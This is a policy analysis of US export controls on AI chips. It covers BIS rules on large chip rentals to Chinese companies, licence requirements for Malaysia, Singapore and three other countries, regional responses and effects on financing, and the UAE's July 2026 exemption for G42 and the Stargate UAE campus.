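Many chips had reached Southeast Asia before the rule existed, and renting out a chip is not an export under BIS's old opinions on cloud computing. BIS therefore used an older part of its regulations, which treats a change of end use within a foreign country as a transfer. Switching a data centre in Johor from serving a Malaysian bank to giving a Chinese developer more than 12,000,000 TPP counts as a transfer, even though the chips have not moved. Whoever makes the transfer, including the owner or operator, now needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original sale.

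A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Otherwise it must stop the service or "face future export restrictions". BIS requires operators to have the licence by that date, so applying before the deadline may not be enough if officials are slow to decide.

The threat is to future chip supplies because BIS has little direct control over a server already running in Malaysia. But AI chips go out of date quickly, and a neocloud that can't buy the next generation will lose its customers. For most operators, being cut off is probably a more serious threat than a fine.

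BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. It reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption depends on how the chips are used, although Garekar describes it as covering online retailers and social media companies. A data centre would not need a licence to rent ByteDance 5,000 H100s for choosing TikTok videos, but it would need one if ByteDance used the same chips to train a chatbot.

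The exception is hard to police because the same hardware can do both jobs. A cloud company can usually see how busy its chips are but not what a customer is computing, and many customers would object if it looked. The company can require customers to promise in their contracts how they will use the chips, but it would need access to their software or records to check.

BIS will review licence applications for rentals case by case. It is stricter about deliveries, and still presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to receive H100s at its own data centre in Johor. The difference makes some sense, because with a rental somebody else holds the chips and can cut the customer off, and BIS can write that into the licence. But the agency has not yet built up a record of decisions on rentals, so nobody knows how often it will approve them.

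### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule depends on where the chips are going. BIS restored the licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that the AI Diffusion Rule had absorbed, and added the five countries, which it considers to have a higher than normal risk of diversion. BIS can add others later. This part has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold, so in principle it covers even a Malaysian university buying a single server of H100s.

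Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt from the five-country requirement if the chip supplier reports the transaction to BIS. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor there needs one. The exemption does not cover large rentals, so Amazon's supplier would still need a licence if it knew the chips would serve Chinese companies above the threshold.

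The table shows how the two parts combine for a shipment of H100s.

| Who receives the chips | Large rentals to Chinese companies? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American company in Malaysia | No | No, but the supplier must report |
| American company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | No | Yes |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes, under both parts |
| Japanese company in Japan | No | No |
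| Japanese company in Japan | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese company in any of these countries | Either | Yes, as since November 2023 |

Malaysian companies may still do well as landlords. If an American cloud company owns the chips, a local firm can provide the building, power and cooling without a licence for the hardware. The rule instead disadvantages local neoclouds, which buy chips and rent them out themselves.

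BIS also tightened the rules for chip factories. It presumes that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre product unless the maker can show otherwise. It has now removed some of the ways to rebut this presumption for chips whose designers are based in certain countries or have parent companies there. The change is meant to stop companies that can't buy Nvidia's AI chips from designing their own and having them made abroad. BIS also repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

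### What the threshold allows

An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's data sheet for a server with eight B200s, a Blackwell chip, lists 72,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity. Without sparsity, each chip performs 4,500 trillion, and multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of 36,000. The newer GB300 is fastest at 4 bits, with about 15,000 trillion operations a second, for a TPP of 60,000.

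| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 330 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

These are small numbers for the industry. The 760 H100s would fill 95 standard servers, cost about $23 million at $30,000 a chip, and use about 1.3 megawatts. Two hundred GB300s would fill fewer than three racks. Megaspeed agreed to supply Alibaba's unit Apex with the equivalent of 249 such racks, about 90 times the limit. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let one buyer import in a year without a licence.

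To see what a developer could train with this much computing power, divide the threshold by 16 bits. The result is 750,000 trillion, or 7.5 × 10^17, operations a second at peak. With the same 40% efficiency as before, the developer gets 3 × 10^17. A run of 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the usual outside estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, would then take

2 × 10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 67 million seconds

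or about 770 days. The answer is the same for 760 H100s and 330 B200s. It would be about half as long if the developer could do nearly all the work in 8-bit arithmetic. To finish in three months at 16 bits, it would need about 6,500 H100s. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

So no Chinese company can train a frontier model on an unlicensed rental of this size, though it can still train a useful one. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections but the same processing speed. At that rate, 760 chips could train it in about five months. Adapting a finished model takes much less computing, and the same chips could complete a run of 10^23 operations in four days.

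The threshold is looser still for companies that want to serve users. Many large models now use only a fraction of their weights for each token (a word or part of a word). Suppose a model has a trillion weights and uses 50 billion of them per token. Each weight used takes a multiplication and an addition, so a token takes about 100 billion operations. At 8 bits, the threshold allows 1.5 × 10^18 operations a second. If the service achieves 10% of that on average, it can process 1.5 million tokens a second, or 130 billion a day.

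At 10,000 tokens per person per day, counting both questions and answers, that is enough for about 13 million people. The assumptions are rough, and the true number would be lower because demand peaks at certain hours, but a popular chatbot could still run on less than the threshold. AI agents use far more tokens. If an agent working all day uses 10 million, the same chips could support only about 13,000 agents.

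BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from training or running advanced models on American chips. The threshold is much more effective against training than against running models.

### Malaysia's response

Under American pressure, Malaysia had introduced its own chip controls more than a year earlier. Since July 2025 exporters have needed a Malaysian permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country. Importers need no licence, and data centres do not have to tell the government who their users are, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). The permit therefore addresses smuggling but does not cover rentals, because a Chinese customer that trains a model in Johor and downloads it has not taken a chip out of Malaysia.

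Teoh also reports an industry estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. This estimate makes the high estimates of Chinese rentals in Johor a little more plausible, but it includes online shops and other services that may not use advanced chips.

Nvidia also required its cloud partners to collect some information about their customers and to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. For a partner with 60,000 H100s, 49% would be about 29,000 chips, or nearly 40 times the new threshold, so Nvidia's limit did not prevent a Chinese customer from training a very large model.

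On 10 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Two days later he said that if the company had bought chips for its own data centres, he could not see what law would justify investigating it. His ministry then announced that it had not cleared anyone and was checking with customs whether any of the chips had left the country. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating the subsidiary, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

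Johari's difficulty was real because using imported chips in Malaysia broke no Malaysian law. He is now considering a new law. Under the plan described in AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), companies that want to build a data centre would have to disclose its operator, its location and the number of AI chips they are bringing in. Officials could then compare the declared number with the number they find on site. To detect the rentals that BIS wants to control, they would also need to know each customer's name and how many chips it uses.

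For now, Johari has told operators to comply with the American rule. According to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026), he plans to notify all 117 approved projects once Washington formally explains its requirements, and is asking for details of the licensing and of how the rule treats data-centre services to third parties. He has also said that Malaysia has received no evidence of tenants illegally re-exporting chips and would need to see shipping documents before acting.

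### Singapore's response

Singapore has not made the American controls part of its own law. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that his government would help American officials check how companies in Singapore use their chips, and would act against businesses that use the country to get around other countries' rules (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). As in the fraud cases, though, prosecutors could charge such a business only if it had also broken Singaporean law.

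Wong thought Singapore could manage the effect on trade, because most of the chips that companies bill to the country never arrive there. Tham cites 2025 statistics showing that Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue but used only about 1% of the chips. Wong said the government was more concerned about the chips that companies and data centres in Singapore do use.

Singapore's government is mainly asking for "trusted access". Its digital development minister, Josephine Teo, met Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of BIS, on the same day, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singapore's users. If those arrangements lead to faster licences for companies that BIS has already checked, Singapore could regain much of what it lost under the rule. Malaysia would presumably want the same arrangements.

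### The effect on financing

Banks pulled back from financing Malaysian data centres before BIS published anything. On 13 November, the day after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stopped. They expected delays of up to six months while they waited for the US government to act. YTL Power, whose data-centre business has a large agreement with Megaspeed, had lost RM5.5 billion that week, about an eighth of its market value.

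The Megaspeed scandal and the expectation of new controls therefore caused the first part of the slowdown, and the published rule added to it. On 17 November, shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

Lenders face a risk because a data centre repays its loan out of rent, and a neocloud pays rent only if it has chips to offer. A banker told Teoh that operators still claimed to have more demand than they could meet, but that this demand was no use if the chips could not come in. Lenders can at least see from the rule which projects need a licence, but they will not know how risky those projects are until BIS starts approving or refusing applications.

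Mustaffa found that investors had become more selective but had not left. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, expected the most trouble for projects that depend on Chinese customers or have no clear way to comply. The Shanghai-based source who once managed a Malaysian project was more pessimistic, and said up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia "may not happen".

In early 2026 the Malaysian utility TNB had agreements for 8,300 MW, of which developers had completed 4,500 MW. Losing half of the rest would remove 1,900 MW, nearly twice what all the country's data centres were drawing in March. But the forecast rests on one unnamed source, which is weak evidence for a loss that large, and some of those projects might have failed anyway. American tenants could also take over some of the space, since they can bring in chips without a licence.

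### China's reaction

China objected the day after BIS announced the rule. Its foreign ministry called the measures "typical economic coercion" and long-arm jurisdiction (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the measures went against an understanding between the two countries' leaders and threatened unspecified countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The warning came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026), so it may have been partly a bargaining position.

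The complaint about jurisdiction has some substance. A Malaysian company may need American permission to rent a chip to a Chinese company, even though neither company is American and the chip was made in Taiwan. Washington argues that the chip would not exist without American designs and tools, and that it may set conditions on their use. The Malaysian and Singaporean governments have not publicly challenged that claim. They depend on the chips, and they have asked for clearer rules and easier access.

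### Hidden parents

The rule depends on knowing who the customer is. A Chinese developer could set up a company in Singapore with a local director, rent chips in its name and pass the access on. BIS anticipated this by covering indirect ownership and services provided "to or for" a Chinese company. Garekar expects that data centres in Singapore will have to audit their clients' ownership for shell companies.

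An audit will catch careless arrangements. If a new company with two employees and no products wants to rent 5,000 H100s and pay a year in advance, a neocloud has good reason to ask where the money comes from. Well-prepared front companies are harder to detect. Megaspeed's registered owner was Singaporean, and two years into their investigation, American officials were still trying to establish who was behind it. A neocloud has far less time to investigate and no power to demand bank records.

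The legal test is where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. A developer founded by Chinese engineers that has really moved its headquarters to Singapore would therefore seem to fall outside the rule without hiding anything, even if most of its staff and users were still in China. BIS could put such a company on the Entity List, but would first have to identify it.

The five-country requirement helps here. Before November 2026, a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia could order H100s without BIS knowing. Now the buyer has to apply to BIS, and officials can ask about its owners, customers and building before the chips leave the factory. A company can still lie, but a false written statement to the US government is easier to prosecute than a false statement to a server maker.

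### Moving elsewhere

The second part of the rule is easier to evade by changing country than the first. The first part's threshold applies to data centres in any foreign country, so a Chinese company gains nothing by renting in Japan instead of Malaysia. Under the second part, a smuggler who used to buy through Malaysia could look for a country where non-American buyers still need no licence. BIS can add that country to the list, as it did with these five, but it will probably do so only after noticing the trade.

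Chinese companies can also divide their rentals. A developer might rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated providers, keeping each rental below the threshold. This would work almost as well as one large cluster for running chatbots, since each site can answer its own users. Training one model across ten sites is much harder, because the chips have to exchange results. Researchers have developed methods that need fewer exchanges, but it is unclear whether using them would make the ten data centres count as "linked".

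The rule does not appear to cover chips in the United States. BIS wrote it for exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, and an American cloud company that rents out a server in Virginia does none of these. It would be odd if a Chinese developer could rent chips more freely in Virginia than in Johor, but the gap may matter less than it seems, because American authorities can more easily demand records from a company on their own territory.

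Finally, the rule may increase smuggling. When Chinese companies could lawfully rent as many chips as they could afford, they had less reason to pay a smuggler. Some companies that lose their rentals will apply for H200s in China under the January 2026 policy, and others will turn to Chinese-made chips. But some will probably offer more for smuggled chips.

### Enforcement

The rule adds a great deal of work for BIS, which had one export control officer for Southeast Asia in early 2025. It must now handle licence applications from five more countries and check rentals around the world. Large rentals are also easy to hide. A 100-megawatt data centre could exceed the threshold with little more than 1% of its power going to Chinese customers, so its electricity bill and server count would not reveal the rental. An inspector would need the customer contracts and login records.

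BIS is relying on others to do much of this. Companies must investigate their customers or risk losing future supplies. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tougher chip licensing or a lower status in the export control system. Malaysia and Singapore both export a lot to the United States, so the prospect of import restrictions may do more to make them cooperate than inspectors could.

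The threat of losing future chips works best against companies with a business to protect. A firm set up for a single deal can ignore it because it never intends to order more.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

BIS also asserts in the rule that some earlier rentals to Chinese companies already needed a licence. If so, neoclouds that signed such contracts, and the server makers that supplied them, may have broken export-control law, which can lead to heavy fines or prison.

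One argument for the agency's position is that the requirement in force since 2023, as BIS describes it, covers chips exported "for" companies headquartered in China, not just those delivered to them. If a Chinese customer chose the hardware, paid for it in advance and had exclusive use of it, a prosecutor could argue that the supplier exported the chips for that customer, even if the invoice named another company. BIS's warning of May 2025 would also count against a supplier who knew that the models were for military intelligence.

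The case against is stronger for ordinary commercial rentals. Wiley says US export controls did not bar such remote access before this rule, citing BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014. BIS calls its rental control "new" and a "logical extension" of the old ones, which suggests that these rentals were not already illegal. Companies could also argue that an agency can't fairly punish them for following its published advice, especially in a criminal case, where prosecutors would have to prove a wilful violation.

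The outcome will probably depend on the details of each contract. A neocloud that rented out part of a shared cluster by the month has a good defence, but the defence is much weaker for one that bought a whole cluster with a Chinese customer's money and promised that customer the machines if the deal failed. Applying for a licence before February is also risky for both, because they would have to tell BIS exactly what they had been renting out and to whom.

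## The United Arab Emirates: Stargate UAE and the July 2026 licence exemption

In July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lifted its licence requirement for a short list of buyers in the United Arab Emirates, four months before it extended the requirement to Malaysia and Singapore. The main local beneficiary is G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that American officials once distrusted because of its business with China. G42 is now leading construction of what could become the largest AI campus outside the United States.

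### What draws data centres to the Gulf

The Gulf states have plenty of natural gas and sunshine, and the UAE also has a large nuclear power station. Cheap electricity helps operators, but as in Johor, the savings are small compared with the price of the chips, and getting power early is worth more. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) estimates that before the 2026 war with Iran, the UAE took about 22 months on average to connect a 100-megawatt (MW) data centre, slightly less than the two years it takes in the United States.

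A GB300 needs about 2.5 kilowatts, counting its share of the rack and 30% for cooling and other overheads. A 100 MW site can therefore run about 40,000 of them. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour each, finishing two months early would bring in an extra $170 million. The extra revenue is useful, but a two-month lead is small, and a six-month delay caused by the war would more than cancel it.

Permits come quickly because Abu Dhabi's rulers control the land, the utilities, the investment funds and, in G42's case, the developer. Their funds can also pay for a project before it has tenants, so developers there depend much less on banks than developers in Malaysia do, where financing stalled in November 2026.

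The UAE is also close to large markets. Mumbai is about 2,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, so a signal could travel there and back through a direct fibre cable in 20 milliseconds. Real cables take longer routes, but the delay would still be short enough for a chatbot.

Data centres let the government earn money from energy without selling oil. A site using 1 gigawatt (GW) all year consumes 8.8 terawatt-hours, which would sell for about $440 million at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. The 400,000 GB300s it could run would bring in about $10 billion a year at $3 an hour each. Much of that revenue would have to cover the cost of roughly $18 billion of hardware before the hardware went out of date, but the remainder could still far exceed the value of the electricity.

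The desert climate is a modest disadvantage. Summer temperatures in Abu Dhabi often pass 40°C, so cooling systems work hardest when households are also running their air conditioners. If cooling and other overheads rose from 30% to 40% of the power used by the chips, the same power supply would run 7% fewer chips.

Water is scarce in the UAE, which makes most of its drinking water by desalination. At the rate AMRO uses for Malaysia, 4.2 million litres a day for each 100 MW, a 5 GW campus would need 210 million litres a day. Modern desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so supplying the campus would take about 31 MW, less than 1% of the campus's own power. The UAE would still have to build the desalination plants, unless the operators choose closed cooling systems that reuse their water.

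The UAE's small population is a bigger limitation. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says 1 GW will be enough to connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models, and it would be far more than enough. If each person uses 10,000 tokens a day, as assumed earlier, 400,000 GB300s could run a chatbot for about 17 billion people, and the UAE has about 11 million. The same chips could instead run about 17 million AI agents working all day, which is still more than one per resident. The UAE therefore has to find most of its customers abroad, so American rules on who may rent the chips matter a great deal to it.

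### G42 and China

G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. G42 owns Core42, which provides cloud services, and Khazna, which builds data centres.

G42 used to buy servers and other data-centre equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that the United States has blacklisted. In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Biden administration officials had pressed G42 to cut ties with Huawei and other Chinese companies. According to Fortune (2023), the newspaper also said the CIA had issued a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao.

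G42 changed course within weeks. Fortune (2023) reported that December that Peng had told the Financial Times, "We cannot work with both sides", and had said the company would phase out its purchases of Huawei hardware. G42 now dates its break with Chinese firms to November 2023.

In early 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chair of a House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider trade restrictions on G42 because of its alleged links with blacklisted companies and Chinese intelligence. G42 categorically denied the allegations, according to SpaceWar, a military news site.

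In October 2025, the Financial Times reported a more serious allegation, according to Middle East Eye. US intelligence agencies had reportedly learned in 2022 that G42 technology had reached Huawei and then China's military, which used it to extend the range of air-to-air missiles. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that is generally hawkish on China, noted that the report remained unconfirmed.

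Even if the transfer took place, it came before G42 promised to leave China, so it would not show that the company broke its promise. It would still matter, because Sheikh Tahnoon was already in charge. A company can replace its servers in a year or two, but American officials would have to decide whether the people running G42 had changed their minds or had only switched suppliers.

### Microsoft's investment and the assurances attached

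In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The two companies backed the deal with a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI. Microsoft said it had closely consulted both governments beforehand. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, later called the partnership a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei.

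The deal gave Washington two kinds of influence over G42. BIS could refuse chip licences if G42 returned to Chinese suppliers. Microsoft also had a financial reason to monitor G42, since a scandal could damage its investment and its relations with the US government. But Microsoft wanted the partnership to grow, so it was not a fully independent inspector.

G42 obtained licences for Nvidia chips in the same period. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the company won the licences and the Microsoft deal because of its security measures, which included screening customers and barring Chinese nationals from working in its data centres.

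### The 5-gigawatt campus

During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). MEXC's *Washington praises G42 safeguards for advanced AI chips* (2026), a reposted news report, says the agreement lets the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's latest chips a year from 2025 to 2027.

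The first large part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster expected to cost $30 billion. G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. At the prices in Megaspeed's records, 400,000 GB300s would cost about $18 billion, which leaves $12 billion for buildings, power and everything else, so the $30 billion estimate is believable.

The United States granted licences slowly. In October 2025 BIS approved exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle but left out G42. On 19 November the Commerce Department authorised up to 35,000 GB300s each for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

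G42 had hoped for 100,000 chips a year, but 35,000 GB300s is still a lot of computing power. Their combined total processing performance (TPP) is 2.1 billion, 2.7 times what the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country under ordinary licences over three years. At 40% efficiency, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

The table compares the authorisation with the campus, at 2.5 kilowatts per chip.

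| Stage | Power | GB300s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 authorisation for G42 | 90 MW | 35,000 | First batch delivered by July 2026 |
| First two buildings | 200 MW | 80,000 | Construction finished, December 2026 |
| Stargate UAE | 1,000 MW | 400,000 | Under construction |
| Whole campus | 5,000 MW | 2 million | Planned |

So the authorisation would fill less than half of the first two buildings. The UAE's annual quota is much larger, and three years of imports at 500,000 chips a year would fill about three-quarters of the whole campus.

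On 8 December 2026 Khazna announced that it had finished those two buildings. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, they were entering commissioning, the stage in which engineers test the power and cooling. The campus was therefore not yet in full operation. The buildings will provide 200 megawatts of computing capacity, although the headline of Nagraj (2026), *UAE–US AI Campus*, describes them as "generating" that amount. The partners had planned to bring this capacity online by the end of 2026.

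The later stages are less certain. Reuters reports that after Iranian attacks on Gulf data centres, officials began considering spreading the rest of the campus over several sites. G42 says work is going as planned. Power could also become a constraint. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could consume a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand. The Barakah nuclear station, with four reactors and 5.6 GW of capacity, supplies about that share, so the campus would need roughly the output of another Barakah.

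### The rule of 10 July 2026

BIS removed the UAE from country groups D:3 and D:4, which cover concerns about chemical and biological weapons and about missile technology. It added the country to A:5, a group of mostly close American allies. Leaving D:4 would ordinarily have ended BIS's licence requirement for advanced chips. But BIS kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted only the recipients listed in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

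| Recipient in the UAE | Can it get advanced chips without a licence? |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes |
| MGX | No, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No |

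The law firm Squire Patton Boggs points out in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that a company missing from the rule's list gains nothing from the new country group. News reports often wrongly described the rule as giving the whole country licence-free access. Still, the listed buyers include the government and most of the companies likely to fill the Stargate campus. For them the change is very large, because the rule sets no limit on how many chips they can import.

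The approvals for G42 and Core42 last only nine months. Under the binding text, both end automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS issues a further notice. BIS's explanation of the rule is less strict. There, BIS writes that the companies must apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by that date, a condition that does not appear in the binding text. BIS does not define the phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. The expiry date is the 270th day after the rule took effect, although Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) puts the expiry 270 days after 6 April.

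Other companies can apply to join the list. The Commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS can revise the list quickly because the list is an administrative decision, not a treaty or law.

Listed buyers still may not use the chips for forbidden purposes or pass them to forbidden users, and a supplier who knows that a violation is likely can still be liable. The exemption applies only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are on the list, so G42 can't import servers and hand them to an unlisted Emirati firm. It is less clear that this limits whom G42 can rent servers to, because under BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, a customer who uses a server remotely does not receive it.

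Just Security warned in July that the rule had removed American limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits had been conditions of G42's licences. BIS narrowed that gap in November with its licence requirement for large rentals to Chinese companies. Rentals below about half a percent of the computing power of the 35,000 GB300s that BIS authorised for G42 still need no licence unless another restriction applies.

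### Why Commerce made the change

The Commerce Department gave both military and commercial reasons for the exemption. In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), BIS cites the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner since September 2024 and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American name for the war against Iran. BIS also says that the UAE has reaffirmed its promise to match its AI investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. In the rule, BIS adds that Emirati investment in the United States exceeds $1 trillion.

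Beyond AI chips, the change lets approved government bodies receive some military goods without individual licences, and BIS removed restrictions on American support for the country's drone programmes. These measures fit the wartime explanation. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also connects the decision to the UAE's growing role in Washington's Iran strategy.

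BIS also praised the UAE's own export controls and said a BIS officer in the country works with local authorities. This reason bears most directly on diversion. Helping in a war and investing in America do not in themselves make a data centre more secure, so the strength of the case depends on how well the UAE and its companies monitor the chips.

### How trusted-buyer conditions work

BIS had already designed a more detailed system for buyers like G42. Its Data Center Validated End User programme, introduced in October 2024, replaced separate licences with a single approval. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (Federal Register, 2024) sets out what applicants had to provide.

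The applicant had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law prevented it from doing so, and describe any business with companies on American blacklists. It also had to explain who could enter the building or log in to the machines, how it would keep banned equipment out of its supply chain, and how much computing power each kind of use would need. Its government also had to give assurances to the US government. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments then reviewed the application.

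An approved company sent BIS a report every six months listing its stock of chips, when they arrived, how it was using them, and its current customers. It had to allow American officials to inspect the site. BIS could limit how much computing power the company gave certain users, and the company could move chips only to its other approved sites.

These requirements are useful mainly because officials can check the information from each against the others. If an operator reports 10,000 chips and ten small customers, officials can ask what the chips are being used for. If an inspector finds only 8,000, the operator has to account for the other 2,000. Prosecutors could also charge an operator over a false report. But the reports are six months apart, so a customer could complete several large training runs before its name appeared in one.

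The July 2026 rule contains much less of this.

| | Validated End User programme | UAE list |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce, State, Defense and Energy | Commerce, consulting State and the national security adviser |
| Customer lists | With the application and every six months | None specified |
| Inspections | Buyer agrees to on-site reviews | No specific terms |
| Limits on computing for restricted users | BIS can set them for each buyer | General export rules |

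BIS can still ask to inspect chips that are subject to US law, but for G42, the table leaves much of the everyday checking to arrangements outside the rule.

G42 calls its security arrangements the Regulated Technology Environment. Semafor reports that the data centres use only equipment from Western countries and keep computing systems physically separate from the cameras and cooling, which makes it harder for an attacker to get in through a badly protected thermostat. G42 also screens customers, staff and visitors, and monitors activity for signs that someone is training a very large model. Training is fairly easy to notice because thousands of chips work together at a steady high load for weeks, while demand for a chatbot rises and falls during the day.

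In February 2026 G42 announced plans to add location checks and cryptographic tracking, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. It wants to combine the data in a "common operating picture" that American officials could see. If it works, they could learn that a chip had moved without waiting for an inspection or a half-yearly report. But the plan was still at an early stage. The National (2026) quotes G42 on its "intent to develop" the system, and the State Department said in April that G42 and its partners were "exploring" it, in a statement carried by Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). The same statement described the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational.

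American officials would need to confirm that the data was complete. The system can't raise an alert about a server that never appears in it, so inspectors would have to compare G42's records with Nvidia's deliveries and with the machines on site. That takes staff, and the head of BIS called enforcement understaffed in July 2026, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026).

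The host government is a weaker check in Abu Dhabi than in most places. Officials who inspect a data centre in Malaysia usually have no stake in it, but the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon, chairs G42, the company that buys the chips. An assurance from the Emirati government is therefore partly an assurance from the buyer about itself. However, Sheikh Tahnoon has the power to make G42 comply, and the UAE would lose a great deal if Washington cut off its chips.

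### The argument over China

Critics worry that Chinese companies will use chips in the UAE to get around American controls. Just Security argues that the United States gave up its oversight without visible new commitments from the UAE on security or its relations with China. It also expects Saudi Arabia, Israel and others to ask for the same treatment.

Administration officials say they have checked G42 thoroughly. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that to the best of his knowledge the company had cut its earlier Chinese ties. He said the UAE had taken "verifiable steps" when Washington raised concerns, and he called G42's monitoring plan "unprecedented". He said this before BIS dropped the licence requirement, when G42 still had to meet licence conditions.

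Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, responded to critics of the July rule by saying that the decision would strengthen AI security and that some of the commentary was inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Saeed Al Hajeri, an Emirati minister of state, described the rule as recognition of the UAE's export controls (Varghese, *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*).

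Al Kaissi's side has a reasonable argument. G42 has far more to lose than a small trading company in Singapore, and would be foolish to risk access to hundreds of thousands of chips to smuggle a few. The April 2027 deadline also gives BIS an early opportunity to withdraw its approval. But this argument is more reassuring about smuggling than about remote access, which can be lawful and is harder to detect.

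The public evidence supports a middle position. G42's past links with Huawei are well established, and its stated withdrawal fits the administration's account. Nobody has publicly shown that G42 diverted chips after 2023, but no public audit appears to confirm that every important Chinese tie has ended. The Validated End User programme would at least have required G42 to keep sending BIS its customer lists, which would have made both points easier to check.

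### MGX and the Trump family's company

The other objection concerns a stake in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. An investment company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Democrats raised with Helberg. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars.

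MGX separately used World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, to pay for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed amount of ordinary money, here one dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and generally keeps the interest. At an assumed 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year while the tokens stayed in use.

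Senator Elizabeth Warren called the July rule "corrupt" and asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler to testify about it. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), she said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty stake. CNBC found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced Commerce.

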